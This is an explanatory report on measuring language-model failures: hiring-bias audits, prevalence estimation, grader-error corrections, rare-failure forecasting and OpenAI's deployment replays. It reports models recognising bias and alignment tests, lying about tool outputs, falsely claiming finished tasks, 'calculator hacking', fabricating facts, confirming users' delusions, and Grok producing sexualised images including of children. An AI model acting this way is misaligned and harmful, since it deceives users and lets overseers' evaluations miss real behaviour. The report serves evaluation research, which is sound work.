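If the separate effects simply added up, Black women would score 0.08 points below white men. They scored 0.38 above, so the interaction is about 0.46 points, larger than either separate effect. A Black name lowered men's scores and raised women's. The average effect of a Black name was a loss of 0.07 points, and an audit that reported this figure alone would have missed both the drop for men and the rise for women.

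The differences are tiny on a 100-point scale, but they matter near a cut-off. If an employer advanced candidates who scored at least 80, Black women would be 1.7 percentage points more likely to advance than white men, and Black men 1.4 points less likely. All five models in the study favoured women, and most penalised Black men.

Other audits disagree even on the direction of the bias. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) measured how often 13 models answered yes to a candidate. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only one that significantly favoured men, while ten of the other twelve favoured women, by 0.2 to 5.8 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo, or at least two versions with that name, therefore favoured women when giving scores and men when giving a yes or no.

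The interaction may not carry over to other tasks either. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) had models play job-seekers reading advertisements and found no evidence that race and gender interact. Race did interact with the advertisement's wording. Language that hinted at excluding some groups reduced interest by 1.31 points among non-white characters and 0.68 among white ones.

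A broader search suggests that most pairs of identities don't interact much. Rahul and colleagues described 10,000 imaginary Indians with six attributes, including caste, religion and sexual orientation, and had models rate their personalities and mental health. Their test flagged 3% of the pairs, or about 22 per model, while the usual test flagged 52. Both tests flagged only about nine of the same pairs, so the usual test missed most of the interactions and raised false alarms. It misses them when two identities shift the ratings in opposite directions, because the combination can then look less unusual than either identity alone.

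The combination of gender identity and sexual orientation made up less than 2% of the pairs but a third of the flags. Even 10,000 people were too few to test many combinations of caste and class. Rahul and colleagues tested one such combination directly by writing four versions of the same person, and found an interaction in 12 of 13 models. These results are ratings rather than decisions, and the direction of the interactions changed with the wording of the prompt, so they don't show who would be worse off.

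### Tests that models recognise

Models can usually identify a bias test when they receive four identical applications under names associated with different races, as a person probably would. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, to rank sets of four applications. When the applications were identical apart from the names, every model ranked them as equal every time. When shown their own task afterwards and asked its purpose, the models identified it as a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time.

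This doesn't prove that the models were hiding a preference. When only a hobby or a neighbourhood differed, they also ranked the candidates as equal and called the tasks fairness tests just as often. Equal ranks are a reasonable answer to otherwise identical applications. Whether or not the models were hiding a preference, the comparison can't reveal a bias that would affect a choice between candidates whose applications differ more.

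Vohra and Ravikiran therefore made a disguised version in which the four applications differed in quality. Across the sets, each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. The models identified this as a fairness test, unprompted, only 2% of the time, and they still showed no clear bias. After collecting extra data for hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran could rule out an average penalty for Black candidates of more than about 0.05 places in the ranking. They could not rule out penalties of that size in lending or medical triage. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places, which was roughly equal to or larger than any group's gain or loss.

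They also tested ratings and yes-or-no decisions. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for the number of tests. They used names covering every combination of race and gender, but their planned comparisons treated four groups separately and included no tests for interactions. The prompts were also minimal. Since Karvonen and Marks found bias only after adding details about the company, these results don't show that the newer models would be fair in a real hiring system.

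Even a carefully matched evaluation can show a misleading difference. In a check on the wording of the prompts, applications with Black names at first seemed to score 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. The names in that smaller sample had been attached to different applications, and the difference shrank to 0.01 once the researchers compared matching applications.

### Political bias in ChatGPT's traffic

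Some kinds of bias are visible in a single answer, for example when a chatbot presents a political opinion as its own. A grader can look for these in real conversations without inventing a second user for comparison. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias.

OpenAI built a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question: neutral, mildly liberal or conservative, and emotionally charged in either direction. GPT-5 Thinking graded the answers from 0 to 1 on five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and the liberal ones produced the most. GPT-5 models'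 bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models.

The five versions often differ in content, so they aren't minimal pairs. On family values, the neutral version is about whether young mothers are happy, while a charged one is about why young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse. The answers may therefore differ because of the content as well as the tone.

OpenAI made the estimate by applying the same grading method to what it calls a representative sample of real traffic. The estimate can be this low despite the test results because charged political questions make up much of the test but are probably a tiny part of what people ask ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't give the share of responses that are about politics, but if it were 1%, a rate of 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of political ones. A rate of 0.01% is also 100,000 responses in every billion.

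OpenAI also gives no sample size or margin of error. Even if the grader found no bias, it would take about 30,000 responses to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%. OpenAI doesn't explain what score counts as a sign of bias either. There must be some threshold, because even the reference answers written as examples of objectivity scored above zero. The test covers only text, leaves out web searches and began with American English, though OpenAI reports that early results in other regions look similar.

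The grader is another of the company's models, and its mistakes could greatly distort such a low estimate. False alarms can't have been common, since wrongly flagging one response in 10,000 would alone produce a rate of 0.01%. Missed cases are a bigger worry because they would lower the estimate unnoticed. Grading one response at a time also can't detect unequal treatment. If ChatGPT gave liberals slightly fuller answers than conservatives, each answer might look fair, and only a paired test would reveal the difference.

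## Estimating how often failures occur in real use

OpenAI's figure for political bias is an estimate of prevalence. Even a very large study can get such an estimate wrong, since its sample may leave people out and its grader may make mistakes. Most methods for dealing with these problems long predate language models, and each relies on an assumption that may not hold for chatbots.

### Random samples

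The simplest method is to draw a random sample of real use and divide the number of failures by the size of the sample. The evaluator first has to choose what to count. Suppose 200 people have 1,000 conversations of ten turns each, and the model fails in 100 of the 10,000 turns. The rate per turn is 1%, but the other rates depend on where the failures fall:

| Location of the 100 failed turns | Rate per turn | Rate per conversation | Rate per user |
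|---|---|---|---|
| 100 conversations with 100 different users | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 conversations with the same user | 1% | 1% | 0.5% |

If a single bad answer can do harm, the share of users who see a failure is probably the most informative rate. It needs to be measured over a set period, because nearly everyone who keeps using a chatbot will eventually see a failure.

Clustered failures also make the estimate less certain, because ten failed turns in one conversation are not ten independent pieces of evidence. A common way to account for this is to resample whole conversations instead of turns when calculating the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) similarly resamples papers instead of pairs, because the 65,704 pairs of review items it compares come from only 82 scientific papers.

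For a failure rate p in a sample of n independent conversations, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n).

With 200 failures in 10,000 conversations, this gives 2%, plus or minus 0.27 points. It works badly for rare failures. With three failures in 10,000, the interval runs from −0.004% to 0.064%, and a failure rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval avoids this. With z = 1.96, its ends are

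(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

which gives 0.010% to 0.088% for the same three failures.

If the sample contains no failures, the evaluator can still calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. When the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n, a result known as the rule of three. If 100,000 conversations contain no failures, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.003%. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day could still fail in about 3,000 of them.

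### People missing from the logs

A random sample represents only the logs it comes from. If the logs cover a share c of real use, then

prevalence = c × failure rate in the logs + (1 − c) × failure rate outside them.

Suppose the logs cover 80% of conversations and the model fails in 0.06% of those. If it fails in 0.3% of the remaining conversations, the overall failure rate is 0.108%, nearly twice the rate in the logs. A larger sample from the same logs would make the 0.06% estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't account for failures outside the logs.

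Many researchers use WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) explains that WildChat's users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish their conversations anonymously. People who had their own subscription, or who wanted to discuss something private, had little reason to accept the offer. Yu and colleagues, who use WildChat to estimate exposure, acknowledge its sampling bias.

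Companies' own logs cover more people, but an analysis limited to users who agreed to share their data misses everyone who declined. OpenAI's researchers also left temporary chats out of their replays. Some people probably use temporary chats for sensitive subjects, so bad advice about health or relationships could be more common there than in the logs.

User feedback is a poor substitute for a random sample. In 79% of the failures that *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* identified in WildChat, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. Conversations that people do rate may also contain more problems than usual, so a failure rate estimated from them can be too high even if feedback misses most failures.

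### Two estimates published in 2026

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or important decisions to the model. The most common severe problem was "reality distortion potential", as when Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these daily.

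The denominator includes many conversations in which such problems rarely arise. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, and fewer than 1% of those had a moderate or severe problem of any of the three kinds, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. If Claude attracted more programmers, its overall rate would fall even with no change to the model. The study also examined each conversation separately, so it could not detect harm that builds up over several conversations.

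The other estimate comes from a random sample of 20,000 images that the chatbot Grok produced between 29 December and 8 January. According to The New York Times (2026), the Center for Countering Digital Hate took the sample and found that about 65% of the images were sexualised, including 101 of children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the total as 4.6 million images, so the sample implies about 3 million sexualised images, including some 23,000 of children. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000 for the number of sexualised images of children.

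The 65% is a share of images produced, so it doesn't measure how often Grok refused a request or how many people made one. The classification relied partly on AI, and a few dozen wrong labels would change the estimate for children much more than the overall figure.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is small, and the Wilson interval for the 0.076% figure is about 0.072% to 0.080%. But Sharma and colleagues first used a small model to discard irrelevant conversations, and in a validation test it kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. If it also discarded a tenth of the severe cases, the rate would be about 0.084%, which is outside the interval. Errors by the main grader could move the estimate in either direction. That grader was within one severity level of the human rating over 95% of the time, but this measure counts a moderate case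 rated severe as agreement.

A grader's sensitivity is the share of failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound outputs that it passes. Together they determine the observed rate:

observed rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen rearranged this to correct the results of medical screening tests:

prevalence = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

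Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the same correction when a language model is the grader, as do several later papers. For rare failures, the result depends heavily on specificity. If a grader flags 0.5% of outputs, the corrected rates are:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.44% |
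| 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.22% |
| 0.70 | 0.997 | 0.29% |
| 0.90 | 0.995 | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.993 | −0.22% |

Lowering sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.70 changes the estimated failure rate modestly, while lowering specificity from 0.997 to 0.995 reduces it to zero. At a specificity of 0.995, the grader would wrongly flag 0.5% of sound outputs, enough to account for everything it flagged. A negative estimate means that specificity was underestimated or that the observed rate is low by chance.

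To estimate sensitivity and specificity, people have to label some outputs that the grader has also judged. Lee and colleagues derive a margin of error that includes the uncertainty from this calibration set. The variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁] ÷ (se + sp − 1)²,

where r is the observed rate among n outputs, θ is the corrected prevalence, sp is specificity measured on m₀ sound outputs, and se is sensitivity measured on m₁ failures.

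Suppose the grader flags 0.5% of a million conversations. In the calibration set, it flagged three of 1,000 sound outputs and caught 90 of 100 failures. The corrected failure rate is 0.22%, plus or minus 0.38 percentage points. More than 99% of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity, so grading another million conversations would hardly help. Estimating specificity to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 11,500 labelled sound outputs.

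Studies often have far fewer labels than that. The grader in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* has an estimated specificity of 0.968, based on 94 cases, so the corrected rate is zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimates specificity for one film dataset from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates are negative. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrects the results for two versions of a test separately. The interval for the difference runs from −14.6 to +19.7 points, so it doesn't show which version had the higher rate.

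The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the calibration set and in real use. The share of failures does not have to be the same in both, as Lee and colleagues point out, so an evaluator can collect rare failures on purpose instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample. But the collected failures have to be as easy to detect as real ones. In the study of Korean financial chatbots, how often a grader caught one kind of inserted error depended heavily on which model had written it.

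A grader's error rates can also differ between the models it grades. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied what happens when an evaluator calibrates a grader on one model and uses the result for another. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. This quantity is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. The correction divides by it, so a low value magnifies any error. Using the same calibration for both models made the better model in biology look worse, with an interval that excluded zero.

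The same thing can happen with small differences in specificity when failures are rare. Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 flags 0.5% of an old model's outputs and 0.4% of a new model's. Its specificity is 0.997 for the old model but 0.999 for the new one, because the new one writes more clearly. Using 0.997 for both gives estimated failure rates of 0.22% and 0.11%, so the new model seems to fail half as often. With the right specificity, the new model's rate is 0.33%, about 1.5 times the old model's.

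An alternative called prediction-powered inference uses a random sample of labelled outputs from each model. In its simplest form,

prevalence = grader's rate in all outputs + (true rate − grader's rate) in the labelled sample.

Suppose the grader flags 0.5% of a million outputs. In a labelled sample of 10,000, it flags 50 outputs and people find 22 failures. The estimate is then 0.5% + (0.22% − 0.5%) = 0.22%. In Fiedler's simulations, a refined version performed much better than the Rogan–Gladen correction when the grader was weak. But Lee and colleagues show that it is biased if failures are more or less common in the labelled sample than in the rest, so an evaluator can't simply add extra failures to that sample.

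*Catching One in Five* (2026) examines agents that carry out transactions for real customers, using a grader that caught only about a fifth of the known types of defect. In one set of conversations the grader flagged nothing. No correction helps in that case, and the true defect rate could have been almost anything. Only as a rough illustration, the paper estimates that if such a grader flagged 10% of outputs, 29% to 56% would be defective.

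### Sampling flagged conversations more heavily

Human labels are more reliable, but people can't read 100,000 conversations to find a few failures. Stratified sampling lets them concentrate on the likeliest cases. A model or a list of keywords divides the traffic into flagged and unflagged conversations, and people then read a random sample of each. The grader's mistakes no longer bias the result, because people decide what counts as a failure in both groups. The estimate is

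prevalence = share flagged × failure rate when flagged + share unflagged × failure rate when unflagged.

Suppose 1% of conversations are flagged. People review 1,000 flagged conversations and find 50 failures, then review 10,000 unflagged ones and find one. The estimated prevalence is 0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 0.01%, or about 0.06%. A simple random sample would need about 41,000 conversations, rather than 11,000, to be equally precise.

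The single unflagged failure has a large effect:

| Failures among 10,000 unflagged conversations | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050% |
| 1 | 0.060% |
| 2 | 0.070% |
| 5 | 0.100% |

That one unflagged failure contributes a sixth of the estimate and about two thirds of its variance. In traffic of ten million conversations, each flagged conversation in the sample represents 100 and each unflagged one represents 990, so one unflagged failure counts about as much as ten flagged ones. One failure in 10,000 unflagged conversations is consistent with a true failure rate between about 0.0003% and 0.056% in that group. Even if the 5% failure rate for flagged conversations were exact, overall prevalence could be from 0.050% to 0.105%.

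Reading more flagged conversations would therefore do little to narrow the range. Skipping the unflagged ones amounts to assuming that they contain no failures, even though people could read thousands without finding one. *Who's in Charge?* skips the conversations that its screening step doesn't flag, and the validation test suggests that this step missed about a tenth of the relevant cases.

Importance sampling gives each conversation its own chance of selection. A selected conversation that had a 1 in 100 chance counts as 100 conversations, and one that had a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as 10,000. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) notes that the ideal method would select only the failures, which is impossible without knowing which conversations failed. If the scores that guide the selection are poor, a failure with a very low chance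 of selection will occasionally be selected and dominate the estimate.

### Weighting test results by exposure

These methods require access to real conversations with the model. Without it, an evaluator can multiply a benchmark's failure rates by exposure, as Yu and colleagues did for Claude 3 Haiku with refusal rates from the benchmark AIR 2024 and frequencies from WildChat:

| Category | Test requests not refused | Share of real queries | Product | Published figure |
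|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 0.000011 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 0.000069 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

The last two published figures don't follow from the formula. They show failures involving violence as almost ten times as common as those involving sexual content, while the formula gives sexual content as about six times as common as violence. The paper's appendix also describes sexual content as more frequent. Someone using the published table to decide which problem to fix first would have chosen the wrong one.

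Exposure weighting assumes that a model fails equally often on test prompts and natural requests in the same category. Critics of single-cause benchmarks doubt this, so the weighting can't settle the dispute. The benchmark prompts ask for things a model should refuse, while a real request in the same category might be for a scene in a crime novel. If Claude 3 Haiku answered 2% of real requests about violence instead of 19.4%, the figure for violence would fall to 0.00016, about a tenth of the recomputed one. In addition, the people in WildChat were using ChatGPT, and Claude's users may ask for different things.

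Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that ordinary rewording, with no attempt at a jailbreak, can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Dividing requests into narrower categories would help somewhat, but each category would still need a failure rate from realistic requests. An evaluator who can run the model on a random sample of real requests from each category is doing a kind of stratified sampling and no longer depends on the benchmark prompts.

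Yu and colleagues also estimated total harm by including the number of users. They tested chatbots on scenarios in which American teenagers sought help with their mental health. In the scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. The estimated total harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol because they estimated that it had about 20 times as many such conversations. Their figures imply that harm per conversation was lower for GPT-5.6 Sol. A regulator deciding where to intervene first may want the total, but a parent choosing a chatbot needs the harm per conversation.

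### Extrapolating to rarer failures

None of this helps much with a failure that occurs once in a million queries if the evaluator has tested only 1,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to forecast such failures from tested queries that came close to causing one. A model may answer the same query differently each time, so a query that got a safe answer may still have some chance of getting a harmful one. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. If a query gets three harmful answers in 1,000 attempts, its elicitation probability is about 0.3%.

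Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line:

log(share of queries above a score) = a × score + b.

Extending the line predicts that one query in n should exceed a score of −(log n + b) ÷ a. (The published version has the wrong sign before b.) The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest values follow one of a few patterns, and Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution.

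For example, suppose that among 1,000 test queries, one in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. A line through these two points gives:

| One query in | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01%, or 10^−4 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.1%, or 10^−3 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 0.56%, or 10^−2.25 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.1%, or 10^−1.69 | Forecast |
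| 1,000,000 | 5.4%, or 10^−1.27 | Forecast |

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by three quarters. The evaluator would expect the worst of a million queries to get a harmful answer about one time in 20, although no test query did so more than about one time in 1,000.

This is a forecast for the worst query, not for prevalence, which would be the average elicitation probability across all queries. Jones and colleagues also forecast the share of queries above a chosen threshold, and the chance of at least one failure among n queries:

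1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ).

If a million queries each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, this is 63%, even though no single query is dangerous.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. In most cases, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it,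 and the simpler method did so 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

The method did better at forecasting the share of queries above a threshold, with an average error of a factor of six or seven. In a more realistic test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly forecast whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

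Measuring these probabilities by ordinary sampling takes many answers, but Angell and colleagues found a method that needed 10 to 20 times fewer. They alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each answer by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the original and 1 in 5 in the altered model, each occurrence counts as 0.0005 of an answer. The method requires access to the model's internals.

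Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and they didn't test what happens when the distribution shifts. They hope past queries will often be representative of future ones, but they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new uses for a more capable model.

The forecast can fail even without a shift. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested it on real WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose for its large error, the forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They divided the prompts at random, so neither a change in users nor a new kind of attack could explain the error.

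They describe two ways this can happen. The highest scores may not follow a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of input on which the model does much worse. A rare combination of causes could easily be such an input. If one query in 50,000 contains a combination that nearly always makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of missing it, while a million real queries would contain about 20. The ten highest test scores would then all come from other queries, and the line through them would not reflect the combination.

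Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores do follow the line. Training one small model this way reduced the forecast's squared error on the toxic prompts by a median factor of 3.3, or a factor of about 1.8 in the error itself. This remedy requires retraining the model, so an outside evaluator who can't do that would have to find the rare combinations and add them to the test.

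## Forecasts from replayed conversations, checked after release

Before a model's release, the developer has no real conversations with it to sample, but usually has conversations with the previous model and can have the new one answer those. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation. Like other samples of ordinary use, these conversations keep their natural mix of causes, and the developer can check forecasts based on them once the model is out.

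### Making a forecast

Williams and colleagues start with a random sample of messages that users sent to the old model. They cut each conversation off after the sampled message and have the new model write the next reply. If the message from the student who wanted two fields of JSON were in the sample, the new model would receive the twenty earlier messages along with the false date, the strict format and the deadline.

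An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet. The researchers add any it finds to their list, write grading instructions for each kind, and then leave the instructions unchanged. The forecast is the share of replies that the grader flags. After the release, the researchers use the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the share it flags with the forecast.

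The new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote the earlier ones. This could hide failures that take several turns to develop, such as a model gradually encouraging a user to depend on it. But in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The study covers GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of its 1.3 million conversations were with GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues forecast 20 behaviours for that model. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include misstating what a tool returned and falsely claiming to have finished a task.

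The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replays more realistic and registered new, blind forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective.

### Large changes and small ones

Williams and colleagues compared replays with two simpler methods. One uses hard prompts, which are real messages that had previously led models to misbehave. The other assumes that the new model will fail as often as the last one did.

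In 13 cases, a disallowed-content failure became more or less common by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Replays predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the hard prompts predicted 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed on any prompt and the predicted change was therefore always zero. Without extremism, replays were right in 9 of 10 cases and the hard prompts in 7 of 10. Replays got all three extremism changes right, but the forecast rates were only one or two replies in 100,000 and probably depended on just a few flagged replies.

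In the 14 cases with smaller changes, replays predicted the direction correctly 8 times and the hard prompts did so 9 times, so neither did much better than guessing. Mistakes about small changes matter less, but developers don't know which changes were large until after release.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Here are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's real rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's real rate |
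|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |

Lying about tools became three times as common, almost exactly as the replays predicted. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replays predicted a large fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

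Overall, replays did not beat the assumption of no change. They did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but the planned test compared the average of a penalty,

penalty = −r × log(p) − (1 − r) × log(1 − p),

where p is the forecast and r is the rate after release. Being wrong by a given factor costs more when the failure is common. The replays gained a lot on lying about tools, lost slightly more on fabricated facts, and lost again on calculator hacking. The remaining behaviours made little difference. The p-value was 0.66, which means that a method with no real advantage would do at least this well about two times in three.

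The study's other figures look better, with a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale between forecast and real rates across 60 forecasts for three models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be 15 or 6.7. But for GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that assume no change, with a median error of about 1.5 for both. A high correlation is easy to get because most failures stay about as common or rare as they were.

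Replays are more useful for behaviours whose rates change. Eleven of the 20 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for eight of those the replays gave a closer forecast than the old rate did.

### Selected messages and isolated causes

The hard prompts don't give real-world rates directly. For each kind of content, Williams and colleagues therefore fitted a line to the results of earlier models:

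log(rate in real use) = a × log(share of hard prompts failed) + b.

Each line is based on only three models. GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent crime, so the line predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 replies. The replays predicted 12.0, and the real rate was 11.4. Replays gave more accurate forecasts for six of the nine kinds of content that could be compared (p = 0.047). The researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the results, and they say this test should not count as confirmatory.

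The study didn't include any single-cause tests, so this result isn't evidence against them. The hard prompts came from real conversations and could contain as many causes as any other message. They differ from the replayed messages because OpenAI chose them for having caused failures. The comparison therefore suggests that messages chosen for past failures are a poor guide to how often a new model will fail. Finding out whether single-cause prompts also predict failure rates poorly would require running them on the same models and converting the results to rates in the same way.

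### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the replay differs from the real product, or because people's conversations have changed. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 30 of every 100,000 real replies, but in only 10 of every 100,000 when GPT-5.4 replays the same kind of conversation. The model and the conversations are the same, so the replay environment must be lowering the rate by a factor of 3. If the rate is 12 per 100,000 when GPT-5.4 replays GPT-5.2's conversations, the older conversations raise it by a factor of 1.2. The two errors partly cancel, and the forecast of 12 is too low by a factor of 2.5.

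In the study, most of the large errors came from the replay environment. With a perfect one, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this.

This suggests that the mix of causes in people's conversations doesn't change much between releases, which supports using old logs. But these releases were only a few months apart. A model with new tools might attract quite different requests, and the study doesn't test that.

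Failure rates also varied while the same model was in use, and for the typical behaviour they varied more within one release than between one release and the next. Some of this variation may have come from changes OpenAI was making to ChatGPT's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. Williams and colleagues think using only the most recent conversations might have improved their forecasts.

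The audit for new behaviours has had one success, in a retrospective test on replays for GPT-5.1, where it would have found calculator hacking before the model's release. However, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 was relatively easy to find because it had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and still uses adversarial tests for those. Oversampling risky conversations could lower that limit, but only for failures whose causes appear in the old conversations.

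### Replaying an agent's work

The files and websites that an agent used may have changed since the original session, and an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses when they replayed about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

To check the result, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first it chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

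When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions in this environment, its rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. Forecasting a new model's behaviour is harder because it may take a very different approach to a task, which makes the original session less useful for working out how the tools would have responded.

### Telling a test from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model to classify each conversation as a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about who might be overseeing or grading it.

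| Source | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (software repairs) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

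Scheming means secretly working against the people in charge, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Across all the traditional tests, including two not in the table, the detector classified 98.9% to 100% of runs as tests. It seemed to rely largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified were mostly from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

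The first column shows only that the model can recognise a test when asked. It recognised nearly all the AIME problems as tests but rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. The 26.8% for scheming also generalises poorly, because nearly all of it comes from one group of about 6,000 runs that tested for sabotage of safety evaluations. In eight of the other 14 groups, the model never mentioned a test.

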